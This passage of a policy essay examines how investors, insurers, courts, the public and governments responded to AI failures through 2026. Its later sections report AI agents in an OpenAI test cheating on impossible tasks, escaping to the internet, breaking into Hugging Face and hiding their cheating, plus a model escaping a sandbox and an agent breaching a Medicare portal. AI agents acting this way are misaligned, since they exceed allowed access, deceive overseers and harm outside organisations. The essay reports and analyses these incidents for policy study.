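The earlier figures aren't fully comparable with those from 2021 onward, when many people said they were unsure. Fear rose by ten percentage points after the Uber crash but stayed below its early 2017 level. It did not rise after the Cruise incident. Habituation could explain this, but so could the facts that the pedestrian survived, that another driver had hit her first, and that two-thirds of drivers were already afraid.

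The largest increase, from 55% to 68%, came before the Cruise incident. The AAA linked it to well-publicised crashes in which people had relied too much on driver-assistance systems. These systems need a human to watch the road, so the crashes provided little evidence about cars that drive themselves. If the AAA is right, people generalised from one kind of automated driving to another, much as Longoni and colleagues' participants generalised from one algorithm to another.

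Waymo's ridership can keep growing while most drivers are afraid, because the company needs only a small minority of them as customers. The others have to share the road with its cars, and they will probably hear about more failures as Waymo's mileage grows, even if the cars stay much safer than human drivers.

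## How investors, customers and insurers have responded to AI failures

Researchers have measured how share prices react to AI failures and whether investors allow for AI risk in advance. Nobody seems to have compared a company's first AI failure with its later ones, which would be the best test of the habituation argument.

### Share prices after AI failures

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) is an event study of 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. The failures lowered the companies' value, and small companies' shares fell more than large ones'. Failures of accuracy had the largest effect, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness.

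This order suggests that investors care more about whether a product works than about whom it hurts. But the 120 failures fall into four types, with an average of 30 in each. If returns varied as much as they did after the cyber-attacks that Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali studied, the average returns for two types would have to differ by about two percentage points before we could rule out chance.

Song and colleagues also found that recent failures lowered share prices more than older ones, the opposite of what one would expect if investors were getting used to failures. However, companies have been giving AI more important work, so a recent failure may cost them more even if investors' attitudes haven't changed. The study also came out in November 2024, before the sharp rise in incidents in 2025 and 2026.

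*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports an average short-term cumulative abnormal return (CAR) of −21.04% at five US companies after AI incidents. This fall is about 70 times the average after a cyber-attack in Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali's sample.

Five cases are too few for a general estimate, because one company's collapse could produce the average fall of 21.04%. If one company's shares fell by 90% and the other four by 3.8% each, the average would be the same, but the t-value would be only 1.2, below the level of about 2.8 needed for statistical significance with five companies. The companies with AI incidents also had weaker cash flow and a higher risk of bankruptcy than other financial companies, so some may already have been in trouble.

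The same study reports that the incidents lowered share prices across the financial industry by 0.13% over three days. Financial shares often move more than that in a single day, so five incidents are too few to show that the effect is real.

Tesla is one of the few listed AI developers with a long series of similar failures. Fortune (2016) reported that Tesla's shares did not fall after news of the first death in a car using its Autopilot driver-assistance system. In August 2021 the shares fell by about 5% when the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation into 11 crashes in which a Tesla had hit a vehicle at a scene where emergency crews were working.

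Investors reacted more strongly in 2021, but they were probably responding to the regulator rather than to the crashes, which the press had already reported. Morningstar, an investment research company, kept its estimate of Tesla's value at $570 a share. The comparison also covers only two occasions and uses raw price changes rather than abnormal returns, which adjust for movements in the wider market.

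### What investors expect before anything fails

Investors can penalise a company for AI risk before an AI failure occurs by paying less for its shares. In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) looked for such a penalty after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They argue that the release made investors more aware of the benefits and dangers of AI.

The study used ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters, to judge how well companies managed those dangers. It excluded technology companies to focus on businesses that use AI rather than build it. From one trading day before the release to ten days after it, the average cumulative abnormal return was −2.9% for the worst-rated fifth of companies and +1.0% for the best-rated fifth.

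The gap was much wider among companies with high exposure to AI, which Ceccarelli and Wang measured by employees' skills, the tasks they did and the data the company held. Ratings for privacy and data security also predicted returns particularly well. Other news could have hurt poorly rated companies during those two weeks, but an explanation unrelated to AI would have to account for both patterns.

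Ceccarelli and Wang's model of a company's value is:

value = (normal profit − chance of a failure × expected loss) / (usual required return + extra return for failure risk)

Suppose a company normally makes $100 million a year and has a 2% yearly chance of a failure that costs $200 million. If investors require a return of 8%, the expected losses lower its value from $1.25 billion to $1.2 billion. If they also require another 0.5 percentage points for the risk of a sudden large loss, its value falls to about $1.13 billion, so its shares are almost 10% cheaper even before any failure happens.

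Most of the effect in the study seems to come from the extra return. Protection against large falls in poorly rated companies' shares became relatively more expensive, but analysts didn't lower their profit forecasts for these companies more than for others.

A second test covered the days around 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, a decision that news reports linked to disagreements over safety. Over three days, the worst-rated companies' shares did 0.81 percentage points worse than those of companies with middling ratings, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. But neither the dismissal nor the release of ChatGPT was an AI failure, so the study can't show how investors react to one.

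Ceccarelli and Wang also followed share prices through 2023 and 2024. Among companies with high exposure to AI, an investor who bought the worst-rated shares and bet against the best-rated ones would have gained about 55%. Ceccarelli and Wang interpret this gain as a reward for taking on AI risk. It could also mean that investors became less worried about AI, which would have shrunk the discount on riskier shares and raised their prices.

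Neither explanation accounts for the whole gain. Recovering from a discount of about 4% would produce a single gain of about that size, and a risk large enough to justify a 55% return should have caused a much larger drop at the start. The strategy involved only about 42 companies on each side, so luck probably explains much of the gain.

### Why these findings transfer poorly to frontier developers

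Most research on share prices concerns companies that use AI, not the frontier developers that build the most capable models. *Whose Risks Count?* distinguishes a system's provider from its deployer, the organisation that uses it. Suppose a thousand banks of equal size use the same model, and one bank's chatbot gives customers ruinous advice. That bank may lose 2% of its value. If it then cancels its contract, the developer loses a thousandth of its revenue from banks.

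Frontier developers are also very large. Song and colleagues found that AI failures hurt small companies' share prices most, so the average percentage loss across ordinary listed companies probably overstates the loss at a developer worth more than a trillion dollars.

A failure can also show investors how capable a model is. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that the gap in returns between companies whose shares usually move with AI news and those whose shares don't was wider around major model releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An agent that breaks into another company's computers is out of control, but it has also shown considerable skill. The developer's share price might hardly change if investors' worry about the loss of control roughly cancels out their excitement about the skill.

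News about AI also moves many companies' share prices at once, which can distort an event study. Shares in Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer, which sell legal information and software, fell when Anthropic released an AI tool for legal work in February 2026 (Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen, 2026, *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*).

Suppose news of an AI failure lowers the developer's share price by 5% and an index of technology shares by 2%. If the developer's shares usually move 1.5 times as much as the index, an analyst using a standard event study would attribute 3 percentage points of the fall to the market and only 2 to the failure. The result would leave out more than half of the reaction to the failure.

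### Which developers can investors sell?

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have been publicly traded for years. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic listed on 19 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still private at the start of December and planned to list in the first half of 2027.

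For most of these companies, the share price is a poor measure of how investors react to AI failures. Alphabet's share price depends heavily on advertising, and SpaceX's on rockets and satellites. Anthropic's depends almost entirely on its AI models. But if researchers needed about 120 trading days of earlier prices, as Schatz and Bashroush did, they couldn't study an Anthropic failure from before mid-May 2027.

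The best evidence so far is what Anthropic told investors and what they paid. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks. Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could harm it, even if its own models were not responsible, as happens to companies when investors judge a whole industry together.

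Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Combs, 2026, *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*). The shares opened 34% above the offer price and were still about 14% above it that afternoon.

The strong demand doesn't show that investors thought an existential catastrophe was impossible, because selling Anthropic's shares and buying a supermarket's would make an investor no safer from human extinction. Share prices can therefore reflect a failure that hurts one company more than others, but can hardly reflect a disaster that would destroy all of them.

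Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, which shareholders have no financial reason to consider. The long list of warnings may protect Anthropic in court by making it harder for shareholders who lose money after an incident to argue that the company misled them.

### How pressure reaches an unlisted developer

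A private developer learns what investors think of it when it tries to raise money. In September 2026, OpenAI wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By the end of October, it was seeking about $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to Dina (2026), *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*.

The $150 billion drop in valuation costs OpenAI only about $2 billion, because new investors would get 1.57% of the company for their $20 billion instead of 1.41%. Raising $10 billion less probably matters more, because a developer needs the money for computers. So investors may put more pressure on a private developer by refusing to invest than by demanding a lower price.

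Listed partners can bring daily market pressure to a private developer. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, and in banks fell in June after news that OpenAI might delay its listing. If a safety failure had the same effect, SoftBank would have a reason to press OpenAI for better safeguards. The June fall gave SoftBank no such reason, because investors were worried about when they would make money.

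Large customers can cancel contracts or demand proof that a product is safe. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst says a failure could hurt investors through lost trust among businesses, lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs and slower adoption of AI. A customer that gives an agent access to its computers has more to lose from a failure than one that uses a chatbot to write advertisements, so pressure from customers may grow as developers sell more agents.

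### What happened after major failures

Grok's praise for Adolf Hitler, the most notorious AI failure of 2025, did not keep investors away for long. Eleven months later, SpaceX, the parent company of Grok's developer xAI, completed what was then the largest stock market listing in history. However, most of its investors were probably more interested in rockets and satellites, and they might have paid more without Grok's scandals.

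OpenAI is a better case because its value depends mainly on AI. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility, but introduced parental controls the following month. In July 2026 it disclosed that during a test, one of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* describes this as one of a series of cyber incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models.

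The March figure in the table comes from AiSeek's *OpenAI cuts proposed valuation by $150 billion to $1.25 trillion* (2026).

| 2026 | OpenAI | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| March | Raised $122 billion | $852 billion |
| July | Disclosed the Hugging Face break-in | None published |
| September | Sought $30 billion | At least $1.4 trillion (target) |
| End of October | Sought about $20 billion | $1.25 trillion (target) |
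| 1 December | Had not completed the round | $1.25 trillion (target) |

The reduced target is still 47% higher than the March valuation, so investors evidently didn't think the break-in had ruined OpenAI. But a growing company can lose a lot of value to a scandal and still end the year worth more. The loss was $100 billion if OpenAI would have been worth $1.35 trillion without the break-in, and zero if it would have been worth $1.25 trillion anyway.

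Anthropic's valuation also rose, from $965 billion at its funding round in May (Anthropic, 2026) to $1.5 trillion at its listing in November. Part of the increase is money investors put in.

### Why the autumn sell-off hides any reaction to safety

OpenAI lowered its targets while AI shares were falling. By 30 October the Nasdaq index was 7.8% below its 6 October record, and Dina reports that some investors reduced their commitments to OpenAI because of the sell-off. On 5 November the index dropped another 5.5%. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributed that fall to worries about financing and returns on AI spending, and to concern that the Democrats' election victory might slow data centre construction.

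None of these explanations involves safety, but safety concerns could still have played a part. Fear of stricter rules after the election could partly reflect public anger about AI failures. Reporters also tend to record the reasons investors give, and investors uneasy about a developer's safety record might say only that the price was too high.

Changes in value this large could easily hide a reaction to safety. If the break-in had reduced OpenAI's value by 1%, owners would have lost about $12.5 billion, only a twelfth of the $150 billion cut. Researchers couldn't isolate that loss, because OpenAI has no daily share price and publishes a valuation only when it raises money.

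The sell-off could also lead people to overestimate how much investors reacted to safety. Someone who saw only the July break-in and the lower targets in October might conclude that investors had punished OpenAI for poor safety. But if other AI companies had fallen just as much, OpenAI would have no extra loss to attribute to safety.

### Customers may want fewer safeguards

Safeguards can annoy customers when they block legitimate work. In September 2026 OpenAI warned that its new Astra model might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow or stop users' tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic advertised that its new models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, and that some users would see about 60% fewer interruptions over cybersecurity.

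A more accurate safeguard can interrupt customers less without weakening protection, because it blocks fewer harmless requests. But customers notice each refusal and rarely notice the attacks a safeguard prevents. If they choose developers on this basis, a careful developer can lose business even if nobody has become used to AI failures. Anthropic warned investors that additional safety testing could affect its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

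In its best-known conflict with a large customer, Anthropic wanted more restrictions than the customer did. It asked the US government for assurances that nobody would use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld that decision in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Nolan notes that Anthropic listed the dispute among the risks to its investors.

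Other customers may value the same restrictions, and Anthropic's successful listing suggests that losing favour with the Pentagon didn't severely damage its business. Still, developers who watched the dispute could reasonably conclude that a powerful customer may punish them faster for being cautious than for a failure.

### How insurers can charge for failures nobody hears about

An insurer has to pay a company's claim whether or not newspapers report the failure behind it. If the insurer then raises the company's premium, the company has a financial reason to prevent the next failure, even if the public and investors have stopped paying attention.

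Insurers often set a premium by combining a company's own claims with the average for similar companies:

premium = Z × own average yearly claims + (1 − Z) × industry average, where Z = n/(n + k)

Here n is the number of years of claims the insurer counts, and k is larger when a company's past claims predict its future ones less reliably. The insurer also adds its costs and profit, which the formula leaves out.

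Suppose an insurer counts the last five years and k is also five, so Z is a half. A $10 million claim raises the company's average yearly claims by $2 million and its yearly premium by $1 million. The claim stays in the record for five years, so it adds $5 million to the company's premiums in total. Because the insurer always counts five years, the tenth such claim adds as much to premiums as the first.

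An insurer that counted a company's entire history would react less to each new claim as the record grew, just as investors react less to new information as they learn more about a company. The same claim would add $1 million to the yearly premium after five years of records but only $0.5 million after fifteen. Counting only recent years keeps the penalty steady and suits a technology that changes quickly.

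A short record makes it hard for insurers to distinguish careful developers from careless ones. If insurers rely on the industry average instead, they give little weight to a developer's own record, and a careful developer pays almost as much as a careless one. Insurers could tell them apart by testing each developer's models and inspecting its safeguards before setting a price.

### What insurers won't cover

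Some insurers have excluded AI risks rather than price them. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Under one of them, a business's general liability policy does not cover injury or property damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors or professional mistakes. It applies to claims based on almost any use, sale or development of AI.

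If an insurer excludes AI failures from a company's policy, the premium no longer depends on how safely the company uses AI. A large company would then have to pay for its own failures, so it would still have good reason to prevent them, perhaps more than if it were insured. A small company may not be able to pay. If it has $5 million in assets and its AI system does $50 million of damage, its owners lose at most $5 million, and the victims bear the rest.

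Insurance exclusions could also put pressure on developers. A hospital that can't insure itself against a chatbot's mistakes may refuse to buy the chatbot unless the developer promises to cover the damage. A buyer needs bargaining power to get that promise, so a small clinic will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms.

Insurance also does little to discourage the worst failures. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic warned investors that losses from a catastrophic incident could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise. If a policy pays at most $500 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether the damage is $1 billion or $1 trillion. It has no reason to charge more for the larger disaster, so the premium gives the developer no extra incentive to prevent it.

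### When earlier failures increase the damages

Courts can make repeated failures more expensive for companies. A company can plausibly say that it did not foresee the first failure of its kind. After several similar failures, a victim's lawyers can use them as evidence that the company knew about the danger and did too little. American juries can then punish the company by awarding punitive damages on top of compensation.

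In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a 2019 crash that killed a young woman while the driver was using Autopilot. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had known drivers relied too much on the system. The crash happened three years after the first Autopilot death, which had not affected Tesla's share price.

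Suppose, for example, that a failure leads to $10 million in compensation and may also lead to $100 million in punitive damages. If the chance of punitive damages is 5% for the first failure, the company should expect to pay $15 million on average. If the chance rises to 40% after four similar failures, the expected payment more than triples to $50 million, even if the press no longer reports the failures.

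This also gives companies a reason not to find out about dangers. An engineer's written warning can help managers protect future users, but it can become evidence against the company if they don't act on it. Developers may therefore discourage staff from recording problems, unless courts also penalise companies that fail to look for them.

Shareholders can also sue if they think a company misled them about its AI. According to Johannesson and colleagues, AI-related cases made up more than 40% of the class actions that a Stanford database grouped under current trends in 2025. But shareholders usually have to show that the share price fell when the truth came out, so this legal penalty will also shrink if investors stop reacting to AI failures. Injured people, by contrast, can sue whatever happens to the share price.

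### When lawsuits become a routine cost

A large award may still be small for the company that pays it. The $243 million award against Tesla was about 0.02% of the company's value, then roughly $1 trillion. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate websites. That was less than 1% of its $183 billion valuation that month, and eight months later investors valued the company at more than five times as much. The case concerned how Anthropic had obtained training data rather than what its models did, but it shows that a fast-growing developer can easily absorb a record settlement.

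Companies can also settle before a court decides what they knew. In January 2026 the chatbot company Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits from families who said that Character.AI's chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides or other harm. The companies did not disclose the terms. A settlement can get families money sooner and spare them a painful trial, but the next victim's lawyers can't rely on a verdict, and other insurers don't learn what such a case costs.

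If settlements are predictable, a developer can treat them as an ordinary expense. Suppose it settles 20 cases a year for $5 million each, and a safeguard that would prevent all of them costs $150 million a year. Settling is $50 million a year cheaper, so the safeguard is worth buying only if the average settlement rises above $7.5 million or the developer fears that a case will reach a jury.

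## How the public and governments have responded to AI failures

Voters can respond only to AI failures they know about, while insurers and courts can also act on less publicized ones. Several serious failures became public in the summer of 2026.

The best-known failure happened during an OpenAI test in which thousands of agents were working on hacking tasks. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, about a third of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and the agents had learned in training to keep trying, so some looked for ways to cheat. They got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later told senators that about 1,200 of roughly 10,000 agents had joined a shared message board and that about 700 took part in the break-in. He also said the agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating (Liu,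 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

OpenAI disclosed the break-in in the third week of July. Anthropic then searched its own records and found three similar cases, and Meta revealed another on 6 August, according to *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026), an essay on AI policy.

### What repeated polls show

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of randomly selected Americans. All five found more negative than positive views of AI, but the size of the gap depended heavily on how the question was worded.

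Joining answers to different poll questions into one trend can suggest changes in opinion that aren't real, as two polls from the autumn of 2026 show. In September, 39% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society, while half weren't sure or didn't answer, as Lange (2026) reported in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Three weeks later, 57% called AI bad for society in a poll described in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), and almost everyone took a side. The negative share appears to rise by 18 percentage points among all respondents, but to fall from 78% to 58% among those who took a side.

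The longest series comes from the Pew Research Center, which asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally excited and concerned. The figures in the table are from Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). The 2021 question was worded slightly differently.

| Survey | More concerned | More excited | AI news since the previous survey |
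|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% | |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 10% | ChatGPT becomes widely known |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% | A Cruise robotaxi drags a pedestrian |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% | Yearly count in the AI Incident Database reaches 233 |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% | Grok praises Hitler; Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI |

Concern rose 14 points in the first half of 2023 and has hardly changed since. These surveys predate OpenAI's July disclosure, so they can't measure how people reacted to it.

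Pollsters have also asked, in different ways, whether AI is moving too fast. In February 2026, 63% of Americans said it was advancing "too quickly" (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% thought it was moving too fast. In October, the figure was 64% in an AP-NORC poll (Bull, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Comparing the October figure with Pew's would suggest that the summer's incidents had no effect, while comparing it with YouGov's would suggest that they reassured people. The polls do show that most Americans already held this view before the July disclosure.

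Polls about extinction vary just as much. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in a Politico poll that month, about two-thirds saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity, and 17% were almost certain it could. But in an ABC News poll in October, only 33% saw a high risk of extinction. Overall, about a third of Americans seem very worried about extinction and another third somewhat worried. Without earlier answers to the same questions, nobody can tell how much of this worry is new.

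### Did the incidents make people more worried?

Pew's surveys show no growth in public concern about AI between 2023 and 2026, even though incidents became much more common. Concern should have grown over that period if incidents drove it. The one large jump followed the release of ChatGPT, which was a demonstration of what AI could do rather than a failure.

People could have become more worried about some dangers without changing their overall view. The table shows four questions that pollsters asked twice. The Quinnipiac figures come from Roser and from Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

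| Pollster and opinion | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% (August 2024) | 71% (June 2026) | +7 |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | −2 |
| Quinnipiac: would oppose a new data centre in their community | 65% (March 2026) | 72% (September 2026) | +7 |
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI is having a negative effect on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) | +3 |

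The two Quinnipiac polls are the most useful, because one came before the July disclosure and the other after it. Opposition to data centres clearly rose between them, but the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives did not. Given the sample sizes, the true change in that share was probably between a seven-point fall and a three-point rise. However, this question could easily miss a change in how dangerous people think AI is, because they may fear rogue agents without expecting them to affect their daily lives.

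The Reuters/Ipsos figure for September was the highest since the pollster began asking in March. But the September poll had a margin of error of three points, so chance could explain the increase from August. Both polls came after OpenAI's disclosure, so if the increase was real, a more likely cause is an Anthropic researcher's public resignation in September over the danger to humanity, and the calls for a slowdown that month by the heads of several AI companies. In the September poll, 69% said they had followed news of those calls.

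Jobs and data centres are stronger alternatives to the incidents as explanations for public concern about AI. In June, before the July disclosure, 53% of respondents were worried that AI could cost someone in their household a job, according to Europe Sun's *Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption*. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) also links young adults' rising concern to jobs. Opposition to data centres depends partly on electricity bills. In a Politico poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37% of respondents would support a data centre in their area, but only 12% would if it added $50 to their monthly energy bill.

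These causes are hard to separate from the incidents because the incidents may have produced some of them. Claims Journal reports that the summer's security breaches led Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to promise to slow the development of its most advanced models. If his warning then alarmed the public, what happened at Hugging Face could have indirectly worried even people who had never heard of it.

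A survey experiment could separate them. Researchers would randomly assign people to read about either the July break-in or something unrelated, then ask whether they supported stricter rules. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 55% to 60%, they would need about 1,500 people in each group. To test for habituation, they would also vary how many earlier incidents people read about before the break-in. Longoni and colleagues ran similar experiments, but they compared an algorithm's mistakes with a person's, so their results can't show how much a failure changes people's minds about regulation.

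### Would people vote on it?

Public concern puts little pressure on politicians unless it affects votes. An issue can have low salience, meaning it weighs little in people's choices, even when nearly everyone agrees on it. Elmore thinks this is true of AI, since people distrust the industry and would welcome a pause but don't consider AI their top issue.

When a Reuters/Ipsos poll asked people to choose between developing AI safely and staying ahead of other countries, 73% chose safety and 23% chose staying ahead. If 1% of the first group and 4% of the second would change their vote over AI, a politician who supports strict rules would gain about 0.7% of the vote and lose about 0.9%, even though about three-quarters of the public agrees with them.

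Claims Journal reports that AI became a key issue in the midterm elections of November 2026 and that many candidates in both parties ran against AI expansion. But the reasons it gives are data centres and the fear of widespread job losses, not escaped agents. Investors worried that the Democrats' victory might slow data centre construction, which fits this explanation.

People who live near a planned data centre know where it will be, who is building it and which local officials can stop it, while people worried about rogue agents have no such obvious target. A developer could therefore face strong political pressure over its electricity use and very little over its safety, even though ABC News reports that 73% of Americans see a high risk that AI will hack secure computer systems.

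None of the polls above asked voters to rank AI against issues such as the cost of living, so the number who voted because of AI safety is unknown. An exit poll could ask voters which issue mattered most to them and, if they say AI, which part of it. The second question matters because someone who votes against a data centre may not care how carefully its owner tests AI models.

### How officials reacted

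The habituation argument predicts that officials will respond less to later incidents. In the United States they responded much more. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists several earlier cases that got little attention in Washington:

- In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its coding tool to automate 80–90% of the work in several successful attacks. The main official response was a congressional hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing.
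- Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records.
- In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model had escaped from a test environment and posted on public web pages. The details were in a 244-page document.

After the July disclosure, by contrast, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee called in OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing. The same day, fifteen Republican state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its records. A week later, 51 House Democrats had signed letters to OpenAI and Anthropic demanding answers and calling for hearings (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*).

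The essay suggests that the July case got more attention partly because OpenAI itself stressed its importance. The case was also more serious, because the agents had chosen their own target and exploited a previously unknown software flaw. People may still have become habituated to milder incidents, but any habituation was too weak to prevent a strong reaction to this one.

But some of the official response began before July. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities. In June, President Trump signed an executive order that created a framework for the government to vet powerful models (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*). A new capability may have alarmed officials more than any failure had, as with the public in 2023.

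The main House bill has a similar history. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had published a broader draft by 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced part of it as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, the week of OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits, report incidents and manage catastrophic risks, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The disclosure can't have inspired the bill, since the draft came first, but it may have sped up its introduction.

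### Which measures are in force?

By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But the House was in recess until November, and Trump opposed slowing AI down. On 29 September he announced that AI companies had agreed to police themselves, with outside safety assessments and stricter internal controls.

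The table shows where the main measures stood at the start of December 2026.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| US executive order on vetting powerful models | Signed in June 2026 |
| EU powers to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| AI companies' agreement with the White House | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed |
| Safety bill from Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Outline published on 19 November |
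| EU investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic | Planned, according to press reports |
| Lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in | Filed on 29 September |

The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) presents an outline for bipartisan AI safety legislation. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, including a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law by 4 December.

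At a Senate hearing on 30 September, which Altman declined to attend, the main objection to strict rules was competition with China. Senator Joni Ernst said China wouldn't pause if the United States did. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked. Hawley, who chaired the hearing, favoured making developers pay for the damage their systems cause, which wouldn't require them to pause.

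Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the group that filed the lawsuit in the table, alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer access law. The group is seeking a court order against further break-ins and is not asking for money. OpenAI told WIRED that the case has no merit.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government didn't learn of the incident until September, so for three months the breach could create no public pressure on OpenAI. At the US Senate hearing, Senator Andy Kim worried that many other incidents may never become public.

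The European Commission can already fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the EU's AI Act. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could begin that month. Some lawyers think the Act's exemption for research covers such tests, in which case the Commission may be unable to punish the failures that prompted its questions.

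The EU gave the Commission these powers in the AI Act, which it adopted in 2024, before the 2026 incidents. The incidents may still determine how the Commission first uses them.

### What developers changed

Before the break-in, OpenAI had published rules for handling dangerous models. Under these rules, a model has a "critical" level of hacking ability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified safeguards. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that safety experts thought the Hugging Face break-in showed that OpenAI's models had reached this level. Yet Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that Altman was in Washington the following week to push for a speedy release of the model involved.

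OpenAI did slow down later. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. It then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the rules that followed:

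- Frontier models have no live internet access during training.
- The strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses.
- A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.
- Staff must review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before its release.

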